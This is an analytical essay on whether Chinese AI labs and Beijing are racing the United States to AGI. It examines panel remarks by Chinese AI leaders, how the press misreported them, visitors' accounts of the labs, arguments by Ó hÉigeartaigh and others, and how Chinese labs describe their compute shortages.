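| Lack of interest | Similar omissions by writers abroad; readers who don't raise the subject themselves | Zhihu users raised it often; neither study looked at writers abroad |

Caution best explains the cuts that protect the Party. Lack of interest or space could explain many of the short summaries, since readers of technology accounts may just want to know when AI will learn to program. Duff also thinks both kinds of explanation played a part.

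Comparing the mainland with other places would help to distinguish lack of interest from caution or censorship. Suppose a researcher collected 50 summaries of *AI 2027* by technology bloggers on the mainland and 50 of similar length from Singapore, where writers have less reason to protect the Party. If 45% of the mainland summaries and 40% of the Singaporean ones left out the US-China race, lack of interest would explain most of the omissions. If the Singaporean figure were 10%, caution or censorship would be much more likely. Interviews with a few of the mainland editors could then help to show which of those two it was.

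jeanne_ and eeeee hope that censorship could also reveal what Beijing thinks. If China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they argue, the authorities would probably block foreign forecasts more consistently and promote an official message about China's ambitions. But an order to stop discussing AGI might also mean that Beijing wanted to calm Washington, as it apparently did in 2018. Continued tolerance is just as ambiguous. In WRAL's *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*, Bandurski says that almost any story can become sensitive if it attracts too much attention online. Duff thinks that the Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* probably had more than a million readers in total, but in China even that may be too few for the censors to care.

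## What researchers and founders say about the gap and the rivalry

People who build Chinese models sometimes speak on the record about the United States. The best example is AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Near the end of a panel, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what China would need to go from follower to leader.

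### Four answers and one number

Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI and become Tencent's chief AI scientist the month before, answered first. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao calls the chance "quite high", because Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. For that to happen, Yao said, China would have to overcome its shortage of advanced chipmaking machines, and its AI companies would need business customers who pay well, at home or abroad. Above all, China would need more people willing to bet on unproven ideas.

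Earlier in the discussion, Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in how labs build AI, if one came in 2027, and Yao named OpenAI. Yao's optimism therefore seems to rest largely on Chinese companies making better use of ideas that first appear elsewhere.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a "dangerous question", because people at such an event are not supposed to be discouraging. Lin said that American labs have far more compute and spend much of it on new research, and that wealthy Chinese people prefer safe investments. When Li pressed for a number, Lin said 20% and that even that was very optimistic.

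The other two panellists did not give a number. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, recalled that the internet began in America and that China soon caught up and produced world-leading apps such as WeChat. Yang expected China to do the same in AI, sooner in consumer products than in business software. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company labs. Tang placed hope in younger researchers who take risks and in a better business environment, which the government could help create.

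Tang had been more pessimistic in a talk before the panel. Tang said that some people were excited by China's free models and thought they had overtaken America's, but that the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) reports the remark more mildly, as the gap "may not have narrowed". The translated talk includes no measurements to support either version.

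Later measurements don't support the stronger claim. The UK's AI Security Institute found that by July the best open-weight models had moved closer to the best closed ones. Tang might reply that American labs keep their best work private, which is true, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

The panellists' answers show a wish to catch up and some national feeling. Li asked the question as though the nationality of the leading company matters, and all four panellists accepted that premise and spoke of China's prospects as their own. Yao thought China was already ahead of the United States in some areas of business, design and engineering. But in the translations by ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs, no panellist argues that the first company to reach AGI would keep its lead, or that China would be in danger if an American company got there first.

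Li asked whether the widening compute gap was frightening, and Lin replied that not being the best in the world would be acceptable as long as Qwen's models were useful to society. Lin came close to rejecting the idea that second place is almost defeat, although someone in second place might also say this to be gracious.

Tang spoke quite cheerfully about the domestic competition among Chinese models. Tang used the idiom 你追我赶 ("you chase me, I chase you") to describe how GLM, Qwen and Kimi take turns in the lead, and recalled that Zhipu was in front on the day it released GLM-4.5 in July 2025.

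The panel is a small and unusual sample. DeepSeek sent nobody, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a talk but did not join the discussion. "Quite high" could mean anything from 40% to 80%, so the answers can't be sensibly averaged into a Chinese view of the odds. Lin's one-in-five chance is not small, and it would not reassure an American who fears a Chinese lead.

### How one estimate became a consensus

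Much of the English-language press reported Lin's figure as "less than 20%", as in OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*. The figure is 20% in the published transcripts, or "about 20%" in the version that accompanies Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). In *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, however, Liu quotes Lin directly as saying "Below 20 percent", so the reporters may be right and the transcribers may have tidied his answer. The difference hardly matters, because Lin thought even 20% generous.

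Some reports made a more serious mistake by attributing the estimate to other people. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance below 20%. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) also listed Tencent among the companies warning that China had only a slim chance of catching up. But Yao, Tencent's speaker on the panel, had just called the chance of a Chinese lead quite high.

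The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn similarly attributes the 20% ceiling to "several core figures" in its summary, although only Lin gives a number in the transcripts. It also applies the estimate to leading the next generation of AI methods, whereas Li had asked about the world's leading AI company. Du (2026) was more careful in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, reporting only that speakers thought the gap with the best American models was wide and might grow.

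Other outlets included Yao's more optimistic view. GDN Online opened by saying China could narrow the gap, reported Yao's "high likelihood" and left out Lin's estimate. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* included both, but said Yao considered three to five years a realistic time in which to catch up, when the question was about taking the lead. Someone who read only eWeek and someone who read only GDN Online would have come away with opposite impressions of the same event. Lin, a leading Alibaba researcher, gave China a 20% chance at most, so it is wrong to say that "Chinese AI leaders give themselves less than a 20% chance."

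### What visitors saw

People on stage tend to talk about national prospects, so private conversations are a useful check. In late April and early May 2026, Nathan Lambert spent about nine days visiting Chinese labs with a group of Western AI researchers and writers. Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, met people from Moonshot, Zhipu, Qwen, Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and several other companies. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes them as warm and modest, and writes that America's "cut-throat geopolitical conversation" has not "permeated them at all".

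Some of what Lambert saw supports this. The developers were fond of Claude, although Anthropic doesn't offer it in China, and every researcher who talked about tools mentioned building with it. Developers determined to beat the Americans might have used a Chinese tool instead, even if it was worse. People at the labs spoke of ByteDance as the company they feared and DeepSeek as the one they admired. Researchers often saw the business side of AI as somebody else's problem. A reader of Lambert's post who had met entrepreneurs in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen the previous year reported that most named other Chinese start-ups, not American ones, as their main competitors.

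The US government has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, an interview recorded after the trip, Lambert recalls that people at Zhipu seemed cautiously pleased about the listing because it marked the company as important. They also said they had no idea why they were on the list. Their reaction shows a kind of pride in having a powerful opponent, but not a desire to defeat it.

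The conditions of the visit make it hard to know how much to conclude from it. Lambert says in the same interview that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on meetings, and more at the biggest companies. Some researchers had their managers in the room. Lambert adds that an American company would also supervise such a visit, and that the labs let the visitors in because they are trying to win over Western audiences. People may have been franker in the informal conversations over lunch or in hotel lobbies.

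The post describes questions about economics, social risks and why the labs give models away, but it doesn't mention asking anyone whether China was racing the United States. Lambert seems to have inferred the answer from the tone of the conversations. Relations between the two countries were in the news when the group arrived, with a summit between Trump and Xi approaching and Beijing objecting to Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China. The researchers may not have cared about any of this, or they may have cared and thought it unwise to tell a group of foreigners.

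A commenter on Interconnects who claimed to work at one of the labs wrote that tribalism between Chinese labs is real, though probably milder than at some American ones, and that people may have hidden it from the visitors. The comment is unverified and is about rivalry among Chinese companies, not with the United States. But if employees hide their quarrels with other Chinese labs from visitors, they could also hide resentment of the United States from an American.

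Lambert also corrected the post after publication. He had first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss wider questions to humility, but he now explains that they grew up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. The correction concerned economics and ethics, but it also affects how to read the remark about geopolitics, because researchers who have learned not to comment on politics may still have opinions about it.

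Other members of the group describe much the same mood. An account in Interconnected (2026) says that few of the young researchers talked about the social consequences of their work, and that many saw AI safety as the government's job. The writer considers this reasonable because an ordinary researcher in China has few ways to influence policy. If researchers also see competition with the United States as the government's business, their silence about it reflects how they see their job and is weak evidence of whether they want China to win.

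The same writer admits that the group did not ask about smuggled chips because it did not want to be "naughty guests". In *Eight Days in China*, White describes the hosts as generous throughout. These accounts agree partly because the writers were in the same rooms, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Inside ByteDance

In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Zhang Chi describes a lab that did little except follow America. Zhang worked at Seed, the ByteDance division that makes the models behind Doubao, from early 2025 to early 2026, then left to teach at Peking University. Zhang's doctoral supervisor was Song-Chun Zhu, the computer scientist who thinks China should compete on its own terms instead.

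Seed's leaders wanted their models to rank with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Zhang thought being first in China was a more realistic aim, though ByteDance had not achieved that either. Zhang said the atmosphere was fairly relaxed when asked whether managers told everyone each morning that they had to beat OpenAI. Each team leader was responsible for particular benchmarks, and people worked on the scores because a poor one could damage their evaluations. Beating the American models counted as success, but matching them or being not too far behind was acceptable.

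The lab's goals changed when another lab released something better. In December 2024 the team believed, by its own standard, that it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Then DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and when Zhang joined soon afterwards, the whole department was trying to build a reasoning model of its own. The immediate shock came from a Chinese company, but DeepSeek was itself following OpenAI.

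Zhang hardly mentions national prestige but does talk about company prestige. Zhang's team worked on mathematical proofs and aimed for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but reached silver. Zhang guessed that ByteDance had backed the project because a gold would have been a perfect thing to brag about.

When the interviewer suggested that Chinese models were good at catching up, Zhang disagreed and said the gap was getting larger, "very sadly". Zhang said American labs had better data and could train new versions faster, partly because they had more chips. They also got more feedback from users. Few people trusted Chinese models with important work, so Chinese companies learned less about how to improve them. Zhang suspected that some Chinese companies relied on distillation because it was quicker than building their own data.

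Zhang was mainly judging the tools that write and run programs, and preferred Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to any Chinese tool. Wang Lingyi's commentary put China furthest behind on long programming jobs, so the gap could be widening there while it narrows on general benchmarks. Zhang distrusts benchmarks, though, after a year of watching colleagues train models to do well on them.

Zhang said that colleagues and students would agree that the gap was growing, but that leaders of newly listed companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax would say they were catching up. Such leaders do have a reason to sound optimistic, since they have a share price to support. But Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had warned in the week of the company's listing that the gap might be widening.

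Zhang has biases too. Zhang left ByteDance because the job had become boring, and may remember it unkindly. Zhang also shares some of Zhu's doubts about simply adding data and compute, and now works on making models cheaper to run, which Zhang thinks companies neglect. But as a professor, Zhang no longer has to defend ByteDance's products, and the account includes details that a communications office would have left out.

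### After Kimi K3

Zhang and Lambert both spoke before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some Chinese commentary was much more confident afterwards. On 12 August, Guancha.cn introduced its interview with Cai Cuihong by saying that Chinese models had delivered "one global shock after another" and that American political and technology circles were close to panic. Xiao Qian's China Daily article that month was similarly upbeat.

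Cai and Xiao study policy and don't build models, so their confidence is weak evidence of what people in the labs think. Engineers at Moonshot may well have been as confident in August, but less so in late November, when the best American models were again well ahead. The best way to find out would be to ask the January panel the same question and insist on a number from all four. Lin, who left Qwen in the spring, would now answer from a different position.

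### Which way the pressures push

Everyone quoted here had reasons to overstate or understate their views. Some reasons affect what people say about the size of the gap, and others affect how they talk about the United States.

| Pressure on the speaker | What it does to claims about the gap | What it does to talk of rivalry with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A stock listing | Makes the gap sound smaller | Tones it down, if foreigners hold or may buy the shares |
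| A search for capital or state support | Makes the gap sound serious but closable | Plays it up for officials |
| Lobbying over chips | Makes the gap sound larger in Beijing and smaller in Washington | Tones it down in Washington |
| Official limits on speech | Discourages gloom about Chinese technology | Discourages talk of a race for dominance |
| Politeness to foreign guests | Encourages praise for American models | Tones it down |
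| Customers abroad | Makes the gap sound smaller | Tones it down |

In January, Zhipu had just raised HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million) in its listing. A founder in that position would normally tell investors that the company was catching up with its rivals, so Tang's warning is more believable because it went against that interest. Lin's estimate is believable for a similar reason, since Lin admitted that the occasion called for something more cheerful.

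Pessimism can also help speakers argue for more support, however. Tang suggested in the same discussion that the government could help give talented people more time for innovation, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. A speaker who wants money has to describe a gap large enough to need it but not so large that spending would be pointless. Tang described a worrying gap and a promising younger generation, which fits that aim well but may also simply be what Tang thinks.

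The remarks about chips are harder to interpret because they had audiences in both Beijing and Washington. Telling Chinese officials that labs are short of compute strengthens the case for letting in more Nvidia chips, and those officials were restricting purchases of the H200 that same month. But supporters of export controls can quote the same remarks as proof that the controls work. Business Today (2026) reported that the Chinese executives had pointed to the controls as a decisive factor in the global race. A company that mainly wanted Washington to lift the controls would do better to say it was managing without American chips. So a complaint about compute at a Beijing summit may be partly an appeal to Chinese officials and investors, though the shortage is still real.

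Foreign business gives companies a reason not to sound hostile toward the United States. Lambert told Shao that a screen in Zhipu's showroom tracked use of its models, and that roughly a fifth of that use came from the United States.

Commercial interests can also influence how founders describe the competition. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and now runs the start-up 01.ai, introduces the Chinese version of an interview by Olcott in *金融时报对话李开复* ("The Financial Times talks to Kai-Fu Lee"). Lee contrasts American giants, which bet on "winner takes all" with closed models, with a resilient Chinese "study group" (共学小组) that shares what it learns. Lee writes that 赶超, catching up and overtaking, is only the first step in technology, and that the real contest is shifting to who can first get AI into factories and the core of other businesses. Lee may sincerely believe this,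 but the introduction also promotes Lee's own products by advising companies to get help from a firm that understands AI, such as 01.ai.

Outsiders can't easily see what effect official limits have. In a New Year address days before the summit, Xi Jinping had praised Chinese AI models for "racing ahead" and welcomed breakthroughs in domestic chips, according to Liu. Tang and Lin could still say in public that China was behind, so the limits don't forbid such pessimism, at least among prominent people at a technical event. It is less clear what a junior researcher may tell a foreign visitor. QbitAI, a popular Chinese AI account on WeChat, ran a teasing article about how Lambert had found paradise in China's AI labs. Readers of Interconnects later found that a link to it no longer worked, and one said it had been banned. Nobody explained why, and the reason may not have been political.

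These pressures make admissions that China is behind more trustworthy, because such admissions can hurt a company's share price and go against the official mood and the tone of the event, although they can also help raise money. Tang and Lin said on a public stage that China is behind, and Zhang said so after leaving the industry, which is fairly good evidence that some well-placed people believe the gap is serious.

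Friendliness towards the United States is weaker evidence, because good manners, foreign customers and the Communist Party's line all encourage it. Lambert would probably have met plenty of it whether or not the researchers privately wanted China to win. Details that came up in passing, such as relying on Claude, fearing ByteDance and aiming for someone else's benchmark score, are harder to fake. They suggest that the researchers are busy catching up and watching their domestic rivals.

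## Whether aiming at AGI amounts to racing the United States

The leaders of several Chinese labs have said that they want to build AGI. Americans often cite such statements as proof of a race, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks the race is largely a Western story. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote the central passage of Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The argument has three steps:

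1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
2. China's government and most of its AI companies are not trying to reach AGI first.
3. So the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

Although the paper's title suggests a broader denial, Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects only the stronger versions of the race story, in which the prize is global dominance, and accepts elsewhere that the two countries will compete in AI as they do in other fields. The third step of the argument, that American companies are racing one another, also doesn't follow from the first two, which show at most that the countries are not racing each other to AGI.

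### Whether one side can race alone

The first premise looks like a matter of definition, since few people would call it a race if only one side were competing. It also raises the question of whether the United States is racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which is odd if it is in a race. They also see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

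But a company can overtake its competitors without trying to beat them. If whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage, a Chinese company that got there first would gain it even if it built AGI to sell office software. Americans who believe this have a reason to hurry, whatever the Chinese intend. In an essay that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

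Intentions still matter to that calculation. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and pauses for twelve. If Chinese labs keep advancing at their old speed, they end up five months ahead. If they mostly reproduce what the Americans have already shown to be possible, they roughly catch up and then slow down. So the first premise is a fair point about the word "race", but it doesn't settle whether the United States could safely pause, which depends on what Chinese labs would do with nobody ahead of them.

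### What Beijing wants

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, it was unclear whether they wanted it, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project to build it. After Zhipu and DeepSeek released strong models in 2024, the government put more effort into getting businesses to use AI, through its AI+ Initiative.

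The article contains a lot about the state but almost nothing about the companies' goals, so it supports only half of the second premise.

In April 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". They disagree partly about the phrase 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo used it in spring 2023, and the Believer argues that the leaders must have meant human-level AI because ChatGPT had come out so recently. The Skeptic replies that a People's Daily article soon explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. When the industry ministry included the phrase in a funding round, the projects involved data centres of 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

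The two also disagree about money. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic points out that this is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American data-centre project. The Skeptic also notes that the Chinese money covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy.

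The best objection is that encouraging adoption and pursuing AGI are compatible. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes them as two parts of one policy, in which breakthroughs would give the state control over general AI and widespread use would make it profitable. The article traces AGI initiatives by Beijing and other local governments back to 2020, and finds "AGI-linked targets" in the AI+ plan of August 2025. Transformer reports that the same plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Both could be right if Jamestown is counting goals that would help with AGI but don't name it. In that case, the targets are weak evidence that AGI is the plan's purpose.

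China's new Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is harder for the sceptics to explain. It encourages researchers to explore paths to 通用人工智能, and separately promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). In ChinaTalk's 2026 study of Chinese plans for self-improving AI, Zilan Qian argues that because the plan distinguishes the two, the first term can no longer safely be read as "general-purpose AI". An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, takes "explore" as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to anything. Qian partly agrees, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and noting that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

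The second premise, as applied to the government, was well supported in 2025 and is a little weaker now. Beijing has publicly said that it is interested in AGI, but not that it must get there before the United States or by any particular date.

### What the founders want

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is harder to make about the companies. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has compared the pursuit of AGI to the Long March. Zhipu's Tang Jie has described research on superintelligence and how to control it, with the aim of leading the world. Alibaba's Eddie Wu says AGI is the company's ultimate goal.

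These are some of the most important people in Chinese AI, and they are trying to build AGI. But only Tang's statement is about being ahead of anyone, and many companies aim to lead the world. Wu makes a commercial argument that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, an AI that could do more than 80% of what humans can do would create the world's largest industry. A company could want to enter that market without caring whether an American company entered it first, especially if it expected room for several.

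Others are less enthusiastic. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the best current AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. In *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), the writer Afra Wang interviews H, an anonymous engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. Wang suggests that when Chinese founders talk about AGI, in the sense of superintelligence, they do so mostly because the word brings prestige and government subsidies. H agrees "completely" and can name only Liang as a real believer. H says Liang is convinced that AGI must be "sparse", like a brain that uses very little energy, and that this belief guides DeepSeek's designs, in which only a small part of the model processes each word.

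Wang calls this a "faith gap" between the two countries. The evidence for it is one engineer's impression of other people, and Wang suggested the idea before H agreed with it. It should still make Americans more cautious about quoting founders, because a founder who says "AGI" to win a subsidy reveals very little about the company's plans.

Companies' spending is harder to dismiss than their statements. Early in 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, compared with the nearly $78 billion Amazon alone spent in 2024. For 2026, Brookings puts the AI spending announced by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The gap suggests that Chinese companies are not betting everything on AGI, but they also have less money and can't buy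 all the chips they want. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused, when a true believer in AGI would have concentrated them.

### Whether a firm speaks for the state

Defenders of Ó hÉigeartaigh can reply that a founder's ambition is not national policy. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 and discussed a government report that ended up promoting AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang was seeking support for AGI, he did not get it.

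State investment has made it harder to treat DeepSeek as a private company with an eccentric goal, whatever the fund's motive. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang reports that the state fund created to finance China's chip industry led an investment in DeepSeek at a valuation of $50 billion. It was the fund's first investment in a company that makes large models, and it chose the lab whose founder is most committed to AGI. The fund may have invested because of chips, since DeepSeek had reportedly delayed its V4 model to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

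Wang also argues that in China the state decides what the future should look like and AI companies help build it. If that is right, a founder's wish to build AGI matters less than an American would assume, because Beijing can ignore it. But if Beijing did decide to race, the founders could hardly refuse. The distinction between firm and state therefore offers reassurance about China's present aims, but much less about what it might do later.

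In the same essay, Wang writes that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all" and that almost nobody in the labs considers them close to Silicon Valley's level. Wang was on the same tour as Nathan Lambert, so this does not independently confirm Lambert's account. When asked about AGI, researchers at different labs gave almost the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them in their own jobs. Wang thinks they were choosing the safest thing to say to foreigners who might write it down. If so, they were probably just as careful when talking about the United States, which is a reason to doubt that they never think about the race.

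### The shock of summer 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote ten months before two Chinese releases that alarmed American technology circles. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), David Sacks calls it as good as the models then available from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

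A later article in The Wire China cites the two models as evidence that Chinese labs were focused on the frontier. It argues that people who thought otherwise mistook Beijing's interest in economic uses of AI for a sign that China as a whole was "not AGI-pilled".

This is a fair criticism of anyone who believed that Chinese labs cared only about cheap applications, since building a model like K3 takes deliberate effort. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had already written in 2025 that Chinese models matched Western frontier performance, and they still saw no race to AGI. Good models show that the labs want to be near the frontier, but not that anyone in China expects the first country to reach AGI to stay ahead for good.

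Tang's exchange with Elon Musk that June shows how easily aiming at AGI gets confused with racing the United States. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) describes an argument over how soon China could close the gap, in which Tang told Musk that Zhipu could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Tang was promising to catch up with an American model that already existed, though the claim sounds like a boast about winning a race. By the time Zhipu matched Fable, Anthropic would presumably have released something better.

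The summer releases do more to weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's third step. If Moonshot and Zhipu can produce models that worry Anthropic, it is no longer quite right to say that American companies are competing only with one another. A better description for 2026 might be that companies from both countries are competing at the frontier, with the strongest in the United States. That is still different from a race between two governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence for the American side of the claim has held up better, since the heads of the leading American labs openly expect AGI soon and are spending accordingly.

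### What "AGI" means in China

Chinese and American speakers can also mean different things by "AGI", which affects how much it matters who reaches it first. People at the leading American labs usually expect AI to learn to do AI research and then build its own successors. Sam Altman hopes to fully automate that research in 2028. Because the process is entirely software, this cycle could repeat very quickly.

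Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and founders expect the loop to involve the physical world. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a "brain" that understands images and language, then giving it hands and feet and letting it learn from the results of its actions. Zhang Bo, a veteran AI researcher at Tsinghua, expects AI to learn first from talking to people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from using a body. Song-Chun Zhu thinks AI has to live among people to acquire values.

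A loop that needs robots runs slowly, which makes an early lead much less valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that each cycle of the loop doubles a lab's speed of progress, and that one lab starts six months before its rival. When the rival begins, the first lab will be working four times as fast if a cycle takes three months, but only about 19% faster if a cycle takes two years. Someone who expects a slow loop could therefore want AGI very much and still see no point in racing to build it.

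Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University scholar who wants Beijing to win foreign markets for Chinese AI, likens the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality, with the hope that a model will one day achieve enlightenment and become a god. Di compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who gets a little better at each trade, and says that the Chinese, deep in their bones, don't believe in gods. This is a sweeping generalisation, and Di, who studies political economy and doesn't build models, has to make an exception for DeepSeek. Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS, who introduces the English translation, adds that Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems is itself messianic.

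Chinese views are more mixed than Di's contrast suggests. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, considers robots crucial but thinks large models will remain the foundation. Wu imagines AI improving itself until it surpasses human intelligence, which goes well beyond doing people's jobs. Qian also suspects shortages have influenced the theory. A lab with few chips in a country full of factories has good reason to favour a path to AGI on which factories matter more.

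Some Chinese labs, like American ones, are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute announced that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organization used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Qian thinks they had no need to hide anything, because automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI. How often Chinese speakers mention AGI is therefore a poor measure of how close their labs are to it or how hard they are trying to reach it.

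### How belief in a race could create one

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about China in 2025, American talk of a race might make the argument out of date. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, that such talk could by itself encourage people to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict, while accepting that it partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the race story's power depends less on its accuracy than on its ability to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

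Americans who believe that China is racing would restrict its chips, speed up their own work and take more risks. Chinese officials would then conclude that the United States means to reach AGI first and use it against them, and would concentrate money and chips on building it themselves. Americans would take that as confirmation that China is racing.

The American side of the race is already visible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, told the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead over China how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Measurements showing that China is behind will not reassure people who think no lead is big enough.

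Evidence for the Chinese half is thinner. It includes Paul Triolo's report of a growing sense in Beijing that the Americans intend to race, and the Shanghai conference participant who said that the White House's language was hurting advocates of safety. Stronger evidence would be a change in what the Chinese government does:

| Sign of a Chinese decision to race | Where things stood |
|---|---|
| A national target for AGI, with a date | The March 2026 plan only encourages exploration |
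| State orders to pool chips for one enormous training run | Transformer found no concerted effort to centralise compute as of spring 2026 |
| Labs keep their best models secret and researchers stop travelling | Zhipu released GLM-5.2 openly in June 2026, but by 2025 China had reportedly warned AI leaders to avoid the United States |
| State money goes to labs specifically to build AGI | The state chip fund has invested in DeepSeek, perhaps because of chips |
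| Regulators stop delaying products for the sake of speed | In 2025, getting a licence for a generative AI product could still take months |

Any of these could also happen for reasons unrelated to American rhetoric. China set up its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and might eventually have backed a lab like DeepSeek anyway. Chinese leaders could also come to believe that AGI is near by watching models improve, or because their own scientists persuade them. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, has a definite view of what AGI is and how machines might refine their own behaviour.

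The timing of a Chinese decision to pursue AGI, and the reasons given for it, would help to separate these causes. If Beijing set a date for AGI within months of an American crash programme, and cited that programme in internal documents, the talk of a race would deserve much of the blame. China would probably have made the decision anyway if it followed a Chinese breakthrough and the documents focused on factories and an ageing workforce. Outsiders may have to wait a long time to see the documents, but they would notice fairly quickly if Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models.

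## How Chinese labs describe their shortage of compute

People at most of the leading Chinese labs agree that they have too few chips, whatever they think about AGI, but they don't all mean the same kind of shortage. A lab can be short of chips for training, experiments or serving users, and it can also be short of engineers' time.

### DeepSeek, 2024 to 2026

The best-known complaint dates from July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek released R1. A Chinese business journalist asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. In the translation ChinaTalk published as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, Liang answered that the bans on shipping advanced chips were the problem, and that money never had been.

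DeepSeek had many chips by Chinese standards. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. DeepSeek had no consumer product in July 2024, so Liang was presumably thinking of chips for research and training.

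Liang also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the world's best labs to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. This fourfold gap reflects how efficiently labs use their chips, so it is in addition to any difference in how many chips they have.

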